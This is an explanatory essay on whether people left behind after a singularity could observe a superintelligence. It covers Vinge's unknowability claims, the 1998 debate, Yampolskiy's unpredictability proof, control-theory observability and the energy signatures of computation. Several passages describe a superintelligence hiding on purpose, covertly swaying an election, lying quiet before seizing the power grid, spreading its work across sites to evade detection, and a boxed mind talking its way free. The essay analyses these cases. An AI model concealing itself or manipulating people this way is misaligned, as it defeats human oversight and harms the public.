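# Could the people who remain after a singularity observe a superintelligence?

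## What it would mean to observe a superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Such an intellect remains hypothetical. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify, because the definition requires breadth. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) requires performance in every cognitive domain to be either far above all humans or optimal. Optimal performance is enough because in some domains, such as tic-tac-toe, humans can already play perfectly and nothing can beat them.

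The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) that a machine that surpassed people in all intellectual activities would also design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines would design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first machine to surpass people in this way the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

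The singularity is the transition that follows when greater-than-human intelligence drives further progress. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the singularity was already under way. Others doubt it will ever happen.

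The remaining humans are people who still have ordinary, unenhanced minds after a singularity. Vinge called them "stay-behinds". In his most hopeful scenario they are treated benignly, perhaps even given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves, so they could wrongly believe they were in charge.

That possibility is one reason to ask whether they could observe a superintelligence. Good's proviso is another, since people can hardly keep control of something if they cannot tell that it is there or what it is doing. Some writers, of whom Vinge is the best known, expect a superintelligence to be so strange that humans could no longer understand the world. Others question whether something that people built, and that acts in the world and uses energy, would escape notice. They disagree partly about minds and physics and partly about what "observe" means.

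### Five senses of "observe"

A person who claims to have observed something may be claiming any of the following:

- *Detection*: telling that something is there, from any trace it leaves.
- *Attribution*: telling that a trace is the work of a mind, and of which one.
- *Recognition*: telling that the mind is superintelligent.
- *Comprehension*: understanding its thoughts, methods or aims.
- *Prediction*: saying in advance what it will do, or what will come of it.

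Prediction comes after comprehension in the list but does not require it, as the chess example below shows.

Observers also differ in what they can see. Someone with internal access can see a system's code, its activations (the numbers that pass through a neural network as it runs) or its written reasoning. Someone without it sees only the system's actions. Internal access can help with all five kinds of observation, but it does not guarantee any beyond detection, since a person can have a program's complete code without knowing what the program is for.

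### Losing to a chess engine

The best chess engines (programs that choose chess moves) surpassed human players long ago. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*. The organisers of the World Computer Chess Championship retired the event in 2024, after fifty years, because they saw no more research value in building stronger engines, as Cui, Ling and Ng note in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026).

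Take a good amateur who has just lost to one of these engines. Detection was no trouble, because the moves appeared on the board.

Attribution is easy if the amateur sat down at a machine labelled "engine". It is much harder online, where the opponent is identified by a screen name and may be a person cheating. *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection*, a set of slides, poses the question "Is this performance really by this person?" and approaches it through how unusual it would be for that player to do so well. The slides compare the problem with doping in cycling. An accusation that a rider cannot climb a particular hill that fast rests on performance alone. An accusation that the rider's haematocrit (the share of blood volume taken up by red cells) is above 50% needs a blood sample, which is equivalent to internal access.

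The amateur also knows that the engine is the stronger player, but may be unable to explain why any single move was better. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* describes a similar case, in which a weak player watches Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster and tries to guess each next move. The spectator can only guess the best move he himself can find, so his guesses would be the same whichever of the two was to play. His belief that Kasparov is better is about the result: he puts more probability on final positions that are wins for Kasparov. A win for the other side would be evidence against his belief, so he can test it without knowing how Kasparov will win.

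Predicting an outcome is therefore different from predicting the moves that lead to it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play those moves and so play as well as Deep Blue. A weaker player cannot do this without a computer's help, but can still predict with confidence that Deep Blue will win.

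Arbital illustrates this with a thought experiment. The amateur assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible next moves, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The amateur's forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, yet the amateur expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move that looked unlikely, the amateur should suspect that it found something good and expect the game to go worse than before. When RandomBlue makes such a move, it has probably blundered. So the amateur's knowledge of Deep Blue consists of knowing that its moves are meant to win and believing that it is good at winning, not of a forecast of its moves.

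This kind of prediction requires knowing what the agent wants and that it is competent to achieve it. In the essay on Kasparov, Yudkowsky compares it to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict each turn but can predict the destination, because they know that the friend wants to reach the airport and is able to find it. The rules of chess define a chess engine's goal, but nobody has such a guarantee about a superintelligence, and an observer who was wrong about its aims would be wrong about the outcome too. Arbital also notes that in a very simple, closed game, people may already know the best play, so even a perfect player's moves would not surprise them.

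People only partly understand how chess and Go engines play. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the game itself, because a move's value depends on the continuations it makes possible and those it prevents, so nobody can judge it from the current board alone. An engine's score shows which move it ranks highest but not the ideas behind the ranking. In a 2026 interview that Cui and colleagues quote, five-time world champion Viswanathan Anand said that people can still disagree with an engine but can no longer explain why.

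Cui and colleagues measured how much of a chess engine's strategy can be conveyed in words. They took 100 chess puzzles, extracted the relevant plans from the engine Stockfish 16, and had language models describe those plans in English. A player then attempted each puzzle using the description. The descriptions improved play over no help, but usually by less than the raw tree of moves did, and a bare list of chess concepts such as "fork" or "king safety" typically added little. The descriptions therefore seem to convey some of the strategy but not all of it. Most of the players were language models standing in for people, a substitution whose limits Cui and colleagues acknowledge, so it is uncertain exactly how much human readers would lose.

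*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested more directly whether people could acquire knowledge found only in a machine. The team studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for patterns that corresponded to plans, and kept those that carried information missing from human games. They turned these patterns into puzzles and gave them to four of the world's top grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters got better at finding its moves in new positions built on the same ideas.

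So people could learn at least some of AlphaZero's concepts that were new to them. The study does not show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because it tested only four players, all among the best alive, and Schut and colleagues had already discarded any concept that they could not teach to another AI system. The team also needed access to AlphaZero's internals. Earlier analysts who had only its games found patterns such as its habit of advancing pawns on the edge of the board, but they were relying on concepts that people already had.

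An amateur who loses to a stronger chess player can detect the opponent, recognize that it is stronger and predict the result well, but understands little of its play and can't predict its moves. So a weaker mind can know something about a stronger one. Not all of this carries over to superintelligence, because chess is a narrow domain with clear rules for who wins. Outside chess, nobody has agreed on what would count as winning, which is one reason it would be hard to certify that a system is superintelligent.

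### Observability in control theory

The amateur sees only the moves. A different vantage point might reveal more, and control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, has an exact concept for how much, called "observability". Rudolf Kalman introduced it in 1960, according to IEEE, the engineers' professional body.

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, distinguishes a system's state from its outputs. The state is the least information about the system's past needed to work out the past's effect on the future. For a set of moving particles, it is their positions and momenta. An output is any variable someone can observe directly. In the working definition from O'Reilly's textbook section *Observability*, a system is observable if its outputs over a stretch of time, together with any inputs it received, are enough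 to determine its initial state. By Kalman's own definition, a system is unobservable if one can describe it so that some group of state variables affects neither the outputs nor the rest of the state.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose a system's state is a pair of numbers, $a$ and $b$. At each tick of a clock, $a$ shrinks to nine tenths of its value and $b$ shrinks to half. In matrix form, the state $x$ evolves as

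$$x_{k+1} = A x_k, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_0 = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix}.$$

An observer cannot see $x$. The observer has a sensor, which a row of numbers $C$ describes, and the sensor gives one reading per tick, $y_k = C x_k$. The initial reading is $Cx_0$ and the next is $CAx_0$. To find out whether two readings are enough to recover $a$ and $b$, write $C$ on top of $CA$ and count how many rows of the result are independent. That count is the matrix's rank. With two unknowns, the observer needs a rank of 2. (Kalman worked in continuous time, but for systems with constant coefficients the test is the same.)

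Start with a sensor that reads $a$ alone, $C = [1 \;\; 0]$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The lower row is 0.9 times the upper one, so the rank is 1. The readings are $a$, $0.9a$, $0.81a$ and so on, and the observer would see the same readings whatever the value of $b$. Further readings add no information, since each is 0.9 times the one before.

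Now swap in a sensor that reads the sum of the two, $C = [1 \;\; 1]$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0.9 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Neither row is a multiple of the other, and the rank is 2. Two readings give two equations, $y_0 = a + b$ and $y_1 = 0.9a + 0.5b$, with the solution

$$a = \frac{y_1 - 0.5\,y_0}{0.4}, \qquad b = \frac{0.9\,y_0 - y_1}{0.4}.$$

If the sensor shows 6 and then 3.8, the state began at $a = 2$ and $b = 4$. The system has not changed, but a quantity that was invisible with one instrument can be recovered exactly with another, so we can't say whether it is observable without specifying the instrument.

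Observability also depends on the system being observed. The summing sensor works because $a$ and $b$ fade at different rates, which lets the observer tell them apart over time. If both shrank to nine tenths at each tick, the rows would be $[1 \;\; 1]$ and $[0.9 \;\; 0.9]$, the rank would drop back to 1, and the observer could learn only the sum. If the rates were different but close, the system would pass the rank test, but small errors in the readings could cause large errors in the estimates. With 0.9 and 0.899 in place of 0.9 and 0.5, the solution divides by 0.001 instead of 0.4, so an error of 0.01 in the later reading throws the estimate of $a$ off by 10.

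Suppose the sensor again reads only $a$, but $b$ now leaks into $a$, so that the next value of $a$ is $0.9a + 0.1b$. The rows become $[1 \;\; 0]$ and $[0.9 \;\; 0.1]$, and the rank is 2, so the observer can work out $b$ from how $a$ changes. In the original system, $b$ was hidden because it did not affect anything the observer could see. To stay hidden in this strict sense, a superintelligence would have to have no effect on anything people measure, or only effects that they could not tell apart from those of something else.

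Kalman's main result limits what testing from outside can reveal. If an engineer feeds sharp pulses into a system at rest and records the response, the record identifies only the part of the system that the inputs can reach and the outputs can show. Any number of systems with different hidden parts would produce the same record. Gilbert (1963) describes an unobservable system as one with modes of behaviour that nobody can determine by measuring the available outputs. Internal access adds rows to $C$, and can answer questions that no amount of outside observation would.

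The parallel is limited because Kalman's theorems are about linear systems, and his observer needs a system's equations to recover its state. Nobody would have those equations for a superintelligence. Recovering a system's state is also far from understanding the system. Schut and colleagues could read every number in AlphaZero's network but still had to invent a method for finding the ideas in it.

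There are four views on whether the remaining humans could observe a superintelligence. Some people think it would be too unlike us to observe, while others think it would be impossible to miss. A third group expects it to be small, quiet or gone, and a fourth expects it to hide on purpose. People also disagree, regardless of which view they hold, about whether humans could recognise an intelligence so far above their own for what it was, and whether they could understand it.

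## The case that it would be too unlike us to observe

The view that a superintelligence would be too strange to observe grew partly out of a problem in science fiction. According to Vinge, writers who tried to work out in detail what technology would do had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set stories about minds greater than their own millions of years ahead. Careful extrapolation now put such minds in the near future, and the writers could not say what those minds would do. Vinge wrote that even interplanetary empires now seemed to require posthumans, as galactic ones might always have.

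Vinge liked to explain why we can't understand the world beyond the singularity by contrasting Mark Twain with a goldfish. Twain, brought to the present in a time machine, would understand our world after a day or two of explanation, but no explanation would work on the goldfish. Vinge thought that every earlier invention had left people in Twain's position, and that superhuman intelligence would put them in the goldfish's. In Wired's *Singular Visionary*, an interview his critics were quoting by 1998, he said that things beyond the singularity are "completely unknowable". He told the writer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the later world is intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge 2007) compares people imagining that world to a flatworm imagining opera.

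### Strong superhumanity

Not every mind that outdoes ours would be this strange. Vinge called a mind like a person's, only faster, "weak superhumanity". He asks the reader to imagine a prisoner locked in a house, with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters. Over several such years, the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Such a prisoner would be dangerous, but people could easily understand what he wanted.

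"Strong superhumanity" is a difference in kind, which Vinge argues speed alone would not produce. He imagines running a dog's mind very fast and doubts that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight, though the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. He believes that many people who speculate about superintelligence picture the weak kind, and that the best guesses about the world after a singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

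If Vinge's dog example is right, there is a gap between dogs and people that speed cannot close. The example doesn't show that there is a similar gap between people and a superintelligence, and Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for that.

Vinge also found it hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like. His guesses mostly concern the boundaries of the self. Strongly superhuman minds could exchange thoughts far faster than speech, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. In a 1996 essay that he attached to his replies to critics, he pictured a worldwide network with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, whose identities keep changing. A huge mind might form to work on one hard problem and then break up into smaller ones, some perhaps the size of a human mind. It would be very difficult to say which mind did something, because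 that mind might not last long enough to be named.

Vinge also applied the idea to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of intelligence elsewhere if it is common in the universe. He suggested to Wired that the singularity might be the answer, because other civilizations may have become so weird that there is no way to interact with them. If so, superintelligence could be common in space without anyone on Earth being able to recognize it. He was tentative about this, and wrote in his 1998 replies that a tendency of intelligence to destroy itself would explain the silence better.

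### From "not understood" to "not observed"

Laid out in steps, the argument from strangeness is:

1. A strong superintelligence would differ from people as much as people differ from animals.
2. An animal cannot understand people or the world they have made, and no explanation would help it.
3. So people could not understand a strong superintelligence or the world it made.
4. People can observe only what they can at least partly understand.
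5. So people living alongside a strong superintelligence could not observe it.

Vinge asserts the first three steps. The fourth assumes that people can't observe what they don't understand, which is false in general. An amateur who loses to a chess engine sees every move but understands few of them, and a dog can tell when its owner comes home without knowing what she does all day.

Another problem with this argument is its use of the opaque wall. The wall keeps writers from foreseeing the future, but the remaining humans would already be living in that future. Twain could not have foreseen the internet, but the time-travelling Twain in Vinge's example would see the screens before anyone explained them to him.

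So the argument needs a better fourth step to reach its conclusion. Two candidates came out of a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organized in 1998. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians email list, as Hanson relates in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

A superintelligence might be unobservable because it would go where the rest of us cannot see. Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, expected most of humanity to take no part in a singularity. If a small group took off "beyond view", he wrote, the bulk of humanity would be unaffected and barely aware of it. In his account, people would fail to notice mainly because nothing would happen to them, not because the superintelligence was strange. Similarly, the sensor that read only $a$ could not register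 $b$ so long as $b$ had no effect on $a$.

Benford's short comment also gives some support to the opposite view. He thought that those who left would still have to protect their physical needs against "outraged humanity", and would have to deal with everyone else to command physical power. People can hardly be outraged by something they are barely aware of. Vinge answered that the departed would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on those who stayed behind. That would remove the inconsistency, but only by cutting contact between the two groups, so that people would fail to observe the superintelligence because it was elsewhere. The physicist Michael Nielsen (1998), in *Singularity: Remarks on Benford's Comments*, was unconvinced for other reasons. He asked what would stop the rest of humanity from following later, and thought the claim needed more evidence.

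The other candidate is Vinge's own, and it does depend on how strange a superintelligence would be. Nielsen had compared superintelligent machines and people to people and bacteria, either of which could claim to be the dominant species on Earth. Vinge liked the comparison and added that people might share the same space with superhumans and see them not as an intelligence "but just another force of nature". His example was the Zones in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, regions of the galaxy where physical conditions determine how far thought and technology can develop. In the email discussion that followed, excerpted in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge sorted possible futures into three groups for planning. The first was that the singularity does not happen "or is not recognizable", so he evidently saw little practical difference between the two.

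In this version of the argument, people attribute to nature whatever they cannot recognize as the work of a mind. People have made similar mistakes. For centuries they fell ill from bacteria and blamed bad air. But they could study the illnesses, and once they had microscopes they found the cause. Similarly, a superintelligence that people mistook for a force of nature might go unrecognized as a mind for a very long time, but physicists would still detect and measure it.

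The suggestion is most plausible if nobody set out to build the superintelligence. Vinge took seriously the possibility that superhuman intelligence might grow out of the internet, or that the gradual amplification of human intelligence might "sneak up on us" through research that did not seem relevant. He also considered a gentle route, "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines together become the superhuman entity. He recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference thought this had happened centuries ago.

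Damien Sullivan, another participant, argued for something close to that in the posts by Finney and colleagues. He pointed out that companies already make things no single person fully understands, such as the Boeing 747, and that a chief executive's decisions draw on more thinking than any one mind could do. Even if people dissolved into an "inhuman soup of thinking abilities", he wrote, an economist might see only a modest rise in national output. A singularity could therefore pass without anyone agreeing that it had occurred. Still, everybody can see companies. Sullivan and a sceptic would agree about what is there and disagree about whether to call it superintelligent, which is a dispute over recognition.

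### What insects know about people

Hal Finney, a programmer, challenged the claim that animals cannot understand people, using insects as an extreme case. He pointed out that insects probably do not understand anything, so their failure to understand people in particular tells us little. A fair comparison has to involve something insects can do. They do have a model of the world, if only in the form of instincts, which lets a butterfly find flowers, avoid predators and rest when it needs to. Finney therefore asked whether this model still works for the insect's purposes when the insect encounters a person.

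He thought it works reasonably well. Butterflies flee from large animals, including people, some of whom are trying to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans without predicting anything else about them. By analogy, people could expect to predict some simple things about posthumans, those that human concepts can express, but to miss nearly all of the posthumans' mental life.

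This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a lesser mind cannot observe a greater one, but it is much less effective against the force-of-nature version. A butterfly that escapes a collector treats him as it would treat a cow. It has detected something big but does not know that the thing has a mind, or what the net is for. Its instinct works because people happen to resemble the large animals that its ancestors had to avoid. The same inherited instincts do not help a moth circling a street lamp. Finney's examples are also all survivors, since species whose instincts failed badly around people are missing from the sample.

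Unlike the moth, people can notice when their expectations fail, build an instrument and compare notes. Hanson's objection to the animal analogy rests on a similar difference. As Vinge summarizes it, a creature with a human level of cognition can understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. The goldfish cannot understand people because it cannot think abstractly about anything, and people do not have that limitation when they try to understand a greater intelligence. *Incomprehensible Minds*, a mailing-list post, makes the related argument that researchers already have concepts for describing many possible minds, and that anyone who believes in incomprehensible ones must suppose that the most important concepts are exactly those that people cannot grasp.

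Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition, and that he had moved some way towards Hanson's view over the previous five or ten years. Perhaps the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no deeper than a human mind and would sit on top of vastly larger unconscious machinery. Such a superintelligence would be a lot like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People might be baffled by how it got its answers, but they would easily notice that they were dealing with someone. The first premise, that the gap would be as large as the one between people and animals, would then be much less secure.

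### How much of "unknowable" survived

Bostrom complained that people used "singularity" for separate claims: that progress becomes extremely fast, that superintelligence appears, and that nobody can predict what comes afterwards. The first two could be true even if the third is false. He considered the third claim very strong because it means that we cannot know what the later world will be like, not just that we know little about it so far.

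The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes Bostrom on some of the things people might be able to predict, including expansion into space and, if several superintelligences compete, some behaviour that follows from economic rationality. Bostrom also thought that much would follow from a superintelligence's values, which its makers should be able to influence. Predictions based on those values would be the most informative but also the most fragile, since they depend on the makers getting the values right.

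Bostrom accepted the goldfish comparison in the sense that people might know in the abstract what a superintelligence will do and still be unable to imagine what life in its world would feel like. But he saw no reason why this should prevent them from making useful predictions. Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and called it ridiculous to claim that no useful predictions are possible, because the laws of physics at least let people rule out some futures.

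Vinge's considered statement in the debate was that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. In *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) wrote that he was now mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though for some reason Vinge still liked the word. Vinge may have meant it somewhat more literally than Hanson concluded. In the same set of replies, Vinge wrote that his intuition still favoured the strong version of the claim, and nine years later he made the flatworm comparison.

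The milder claim is easier to defend, but it does not support the conclusion that people could not observe a superintelligence. Quantum mechanics is harder to understand than clockwork, yet physicists observe its effects every day. Vinge had suggested that after a singularity people might be able to achieve any goal they can state and whose success they can objectively measure, although he agreed with Nielsen that some clear goals are unattainable. People who saw one such goal after another achieved would be observing a great deal, even if they could not follow how it happened.

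Hanson thought the remaining disagreement was about timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that it is hard to place limits on what our descendants could eventually do, but Vinge expected a comparable change within decades. Yudkowsky replied on the list that anyone who accepts that the world in a million years would look unknowable to us already accepts the substance of the claim, and only wants the change to come more slowly.

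Speed does matter to an observer, though, because a slow transition lets people revise their ideas at each step, whereas a fast one leaves them with ideas that no longer apply. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Orban recalls a 2008 interview in which Vinge proposed that, if the transition took years, people might use intelligence amplification to understand it better and take part in it. But people who did that would no longer have ordinary minds, so the proposal would not help the people who remain.

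### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy's paper is the most formal attempt to show that something about a superintelligence must be beyond us. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. He then turns Arbital's argument about Deep Blue into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person would be as smart as the superintelligence, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

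Some notation makes it easier to see how much this establishes. Write $S(x)$ for the superintelligence's decision in situation $x$, and $P(x)$ for the person's prediction of it. Yampolskiy assumes that $P(x) = S(x)$ in every situation and derives a contradiction. What follows is only that

$$P(x) \neq S(x) \quad \text{for at least one } x.$$

The person must be wrong somewhere. The proof leaves it open that they are right everywhere else.

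With a few more assumptions, we can calculate the minimum number of times the person must be wrong. Suppose that the superintelligence makes 1,000 separate decisions, each worth between 0 and 1 points, and that its total is 50 points higher than any person could reach. A person who acts on their own predictions of its decisions matches its score on each one they predict correctly and falls at most one point behind on each one they get wrong. Since the person must end up at least 50 points behind, at least 50 of the predictions must be wrong, though the other 950 could all be right. In general, a lead of $D$ points implies at least $D$ wrong predictions. This fits Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence.

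Real decisions are rarely separate in this way. In chess, a forecaster who predicts 39 moves out of 40 correctly may still miss the one that decides the game. So Yampolskiy's result can have serious consequences even where predictions are nearly always right.

The proof also depends on Yampolskiy's unstated assumption that the person arrives at the predictions by their own reasoning. A patient whose surgeon has explained where she will cut can predict the cut exactly but still could not perform the operation. Similarly, a superintelligence could announce its decisions in advance and keep to them. Someone with a copy of the system and the same inputs might also run the copy and read off the answer. In both cases the person predicts correctly without being any smarter. The argument holds for an unaided person facing a system that does not explain itself.

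Yampolskiy acknowledges most of the other limits. He writes that the result does not rule out better-than-chance statistical predictions. He also accepts that people can often predict the outcome, as the passenger on the way to the airport can, and quotes Yudkowsky on the "weird balance" between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes. He adds a warning that applies to most real tasks: if people know the overall goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better", the outcome is also much harder to predict.

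People can also sometimes predict a system's large-scale behaviour when they can't predict its details. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that repeatedly update according to simple rules. For some of these, the only way to find the exact state at a later step is to run all the steps in between. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that people can still predict the large-scale behaviour of some such automata by ignoring the small-scale detail. It is unknown whether the same is true of a superintelligence.

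None of this concerns whether people would see what the superintelligence did. Deep Blue's developers could not predict its moves, and they watched every one of them. Even the measure that Yampolskiy recommends for unpredictability presupposes an observer. It is called Bayesian surprise, and it is the difference between what someone believes before and after receiving some data. The standard formula is

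$$\text{surprise} = \sum_h p(h \mid \text{data}) \, \log_2 \frac{p(h \mid \text{data})}{p(h)},$$

where $h$ runs over the hypotheses that the observer is considering. Suppose an online chess player thinks there is a 10% chance that her opponent is using an engine, and after a crushing defeat she puts it at 90%. Her surprise is $0.9 \log_2 9 + 0.1 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{9}$, or about 2.5 bits. Someone who never hears about the game still believes what they believed before, and their surprise is zero. A superintelligence that nobody observed would not surprise anyone, so a highly surprising one must be leaving traces that people notice.

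The idea in Yampolskiy's paper closest to Vinge's strangeness is "strong cognitive uncontainability", a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can win using options that people did not imagine, could not invent, and would not understand even if they glimpsed them in advance. One argument for expecting this is that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both belonged to the same species, and we have little reason to think that ours is the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. This is a good reason to expect methods that we would not understand, but it gives no reason to expect invisible ones, since a tenth-century army could have seen an aeroplane.

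The counterargument is that people understand some domains very well. Yampolskiy quotes an example from chemistry: even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold using only chemical reactions without radioactivity. If people are right about such laws, the laws apply to any mind, however strange, and people can use them to work out what it would need and what it could not avoid doing.

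## The case that people could not miss it

The argument that people would notice a superintelligence begins with a dilemma. Either the superintelligence changes the world the remaining humans live in, and they can see the changes, or it leaves their world alone, and it hardly matters to them that they can't see it.

Both halves of this argument are weaker than they look. People can see a change without knowing what caused it, or even that the cause was unusual. Suppose a superintelligence persuaded one voter in a thousand to switch sides in an election with 100 million voters. That would move the margin by 200,000 votes, enough to decide a close race. Nobody would know what the result would have been otherwise, and opinion polls are too imprecise to reveal a shift of 0.2 percentage points. People can also notice an effect too late. Builders used asbestos for decades before doctors established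 that it causes cancer, partly because the disease usually takes more than twenty years to appear.

The other half of the dilemma holds only if the superintelligence leaves people alone permanently. If it did nothing noticeable for ten years and then took over the power grid, people would have had good reason to want to know about it during those years. Benford's breakaway group is a better example of harmless invisibility, if it never comes back.

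So the dilemma still allows for a superintelligence whose effects people attribute to something else. To show that people could not miss it, one has to argue that its effects would be too big or too odd for any other explanation.

### Vinge's later answer

Vinge thought people would notice a singularity, although his goldfish comparison did much to support the opposite view. The science-fiction site io9 filmed him at Comic-Con, and The Kurzweil Library's *When the Singularity happens, it will be ‘very obvious’* (2011) quotes him in that video as saying the event "would be spectacular enough that there wouldn't be any question". The written interview from the same meeting, Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, is mostly about his novels and addresses the point only in its headline, which includes the words "very obvious".

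In the video, Vinge also suggested some signs to look for. Things that no human could explain might begin to happen in the real world, or you might meet people who said that the singularity had happened and who could demonstrably outperform you at everything. He joked that if 2070 came without a singularity, believers would still tell you that it had happened and you never noticed.

Unexplained events are weak evidence of a superintelligence because they are fairly common. Gamma-ray bursts have natural causes, yet astronomers took about thirty years to work out how far away the sources were. Being outperformed at everything is much stronger evidence, but it requires the superintelligence, or somebody it has enhanced, to compete with people.

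Vinge gave a fuller answer in *time will tell*, an interview with Marshall for the magazine 3:AM. Marshall said that billions of ants have never noticed us and that, for all we know, the singularity happened last Tuesday. Vinge replied that a singularity would be "strikingly evident" even if the comparison with ants was a good one. He expected spectacular physical effects and technical breakthroughs that no ordinary human would understand. He also thought that a long-term rise in claims about an "Invisible Singularity" would probably come from enthusiasts who were defensive about the lack of a real one.

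This is compatible with his earlier suggestion that people might take superhumans for a force of nature, since a hurricane is strikingly evident too.

He made an exception for a singularity that came from AI alone, which he told Marshall "might be harder to perceive". This was especially so if the AIs wanted to hide it from people, though he saw no strong reason why they would. His most vivid example of an obvious singularity was waking up one morning to find a proof of the Riemann Conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, as easy as balancing a cheque book. Only someone whose intelligence had been raised by technology could have that experience, so the remaining humans would have to learn of it from somebody else.

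People might have some warning. Vinge's 1993 essay, in the version titled *Technological Singularity*, lists "symptoms" that should appear on the way to the singularity, such as machines taking over increasingly high-level jobs and ideas spreading ever faster. Both also have ordinary economic explanations, so they would alert people to the possibility of a superintelligence but would not show that one had arrived.

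### The heat that computing gives off

All this is one novelist's forecast. Physics offers something firmer, because computing uses energy and the energy ends up as heat.

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 whichever it was before. Two possible states have become one, so the entropy of the memory falls by $k \ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the memory loses. At temperature $T$ this takes heat of at least

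$$E_{\min} = kT \ln 2.$$

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, that comes to

$$(1.38 \times 10^{-23}) \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules per bit}.$$

This is the Landauer limit. Dividing a machine's power by it gives the largest number of bits that the machine could erase each second. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts. At room temperature, that much power could pay for at most

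$$\frac{9.46 \times 10^{8}}{2.9 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{29} \text{ erasures per second}.$$

The calculation also runs the other way, from an amount of thinking to the least power it needs. Nobody knows how many erasures a human-like mind requires, but assume $10^{16}$ a second. A billion such minds would then need only

$$10^{9} \times 10^{16} \times 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{4} \text{ watts},$$

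or 29 kilowatts, about what a dozen electric kettles draw. If the assumption is too low by a factor of ten thousand, the billion minds would need about 290 megawatts, still less than a third of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Real hardware is nowhere near this efficient. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a billion minds at 20 watts each would need 20 gigawatts, or about 21 sites the size of Colossus 2. So whether heat would reveal a superintelligence depends mostly on how wasteful it is and how much thinking it does. The earliest ones would presumably run on wasteful hardware much like ours, but later ones might not.

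The limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can erase each bit with less energy, which is one reason some writers expect advanced minds to stay small or go somewhere cold. The limit also applies only to erasing information, so a computer that could run its steps backwards instead of discarding intermediate results could in principle use less energy than the limit.

### Power use as a sign of large AI systems

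A site that draws 946 megawatts is hard to hide. It needs power lines or generators to supply the electricity and a large cooling plant to remove the heat. People could find it without understanding AI, since an electricity company could notice the demand and a neighbour could hear the fans.

But they would have found a data centre, and people already know about data centres. Its total power draw is little help in telling whether the chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or running a superintelligence. A billion minds running at the Landauer limit in Colossus 2 would add 0.003% to its power use, far too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. A larger and less efficient system could spread its work over many sites, each with an innocent reason to exist. Power data therefore help people find where a very large AI system could be running, which is useful for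 verifying an agreement to limit such systems, but they do not show whether a superintelligence is running there.

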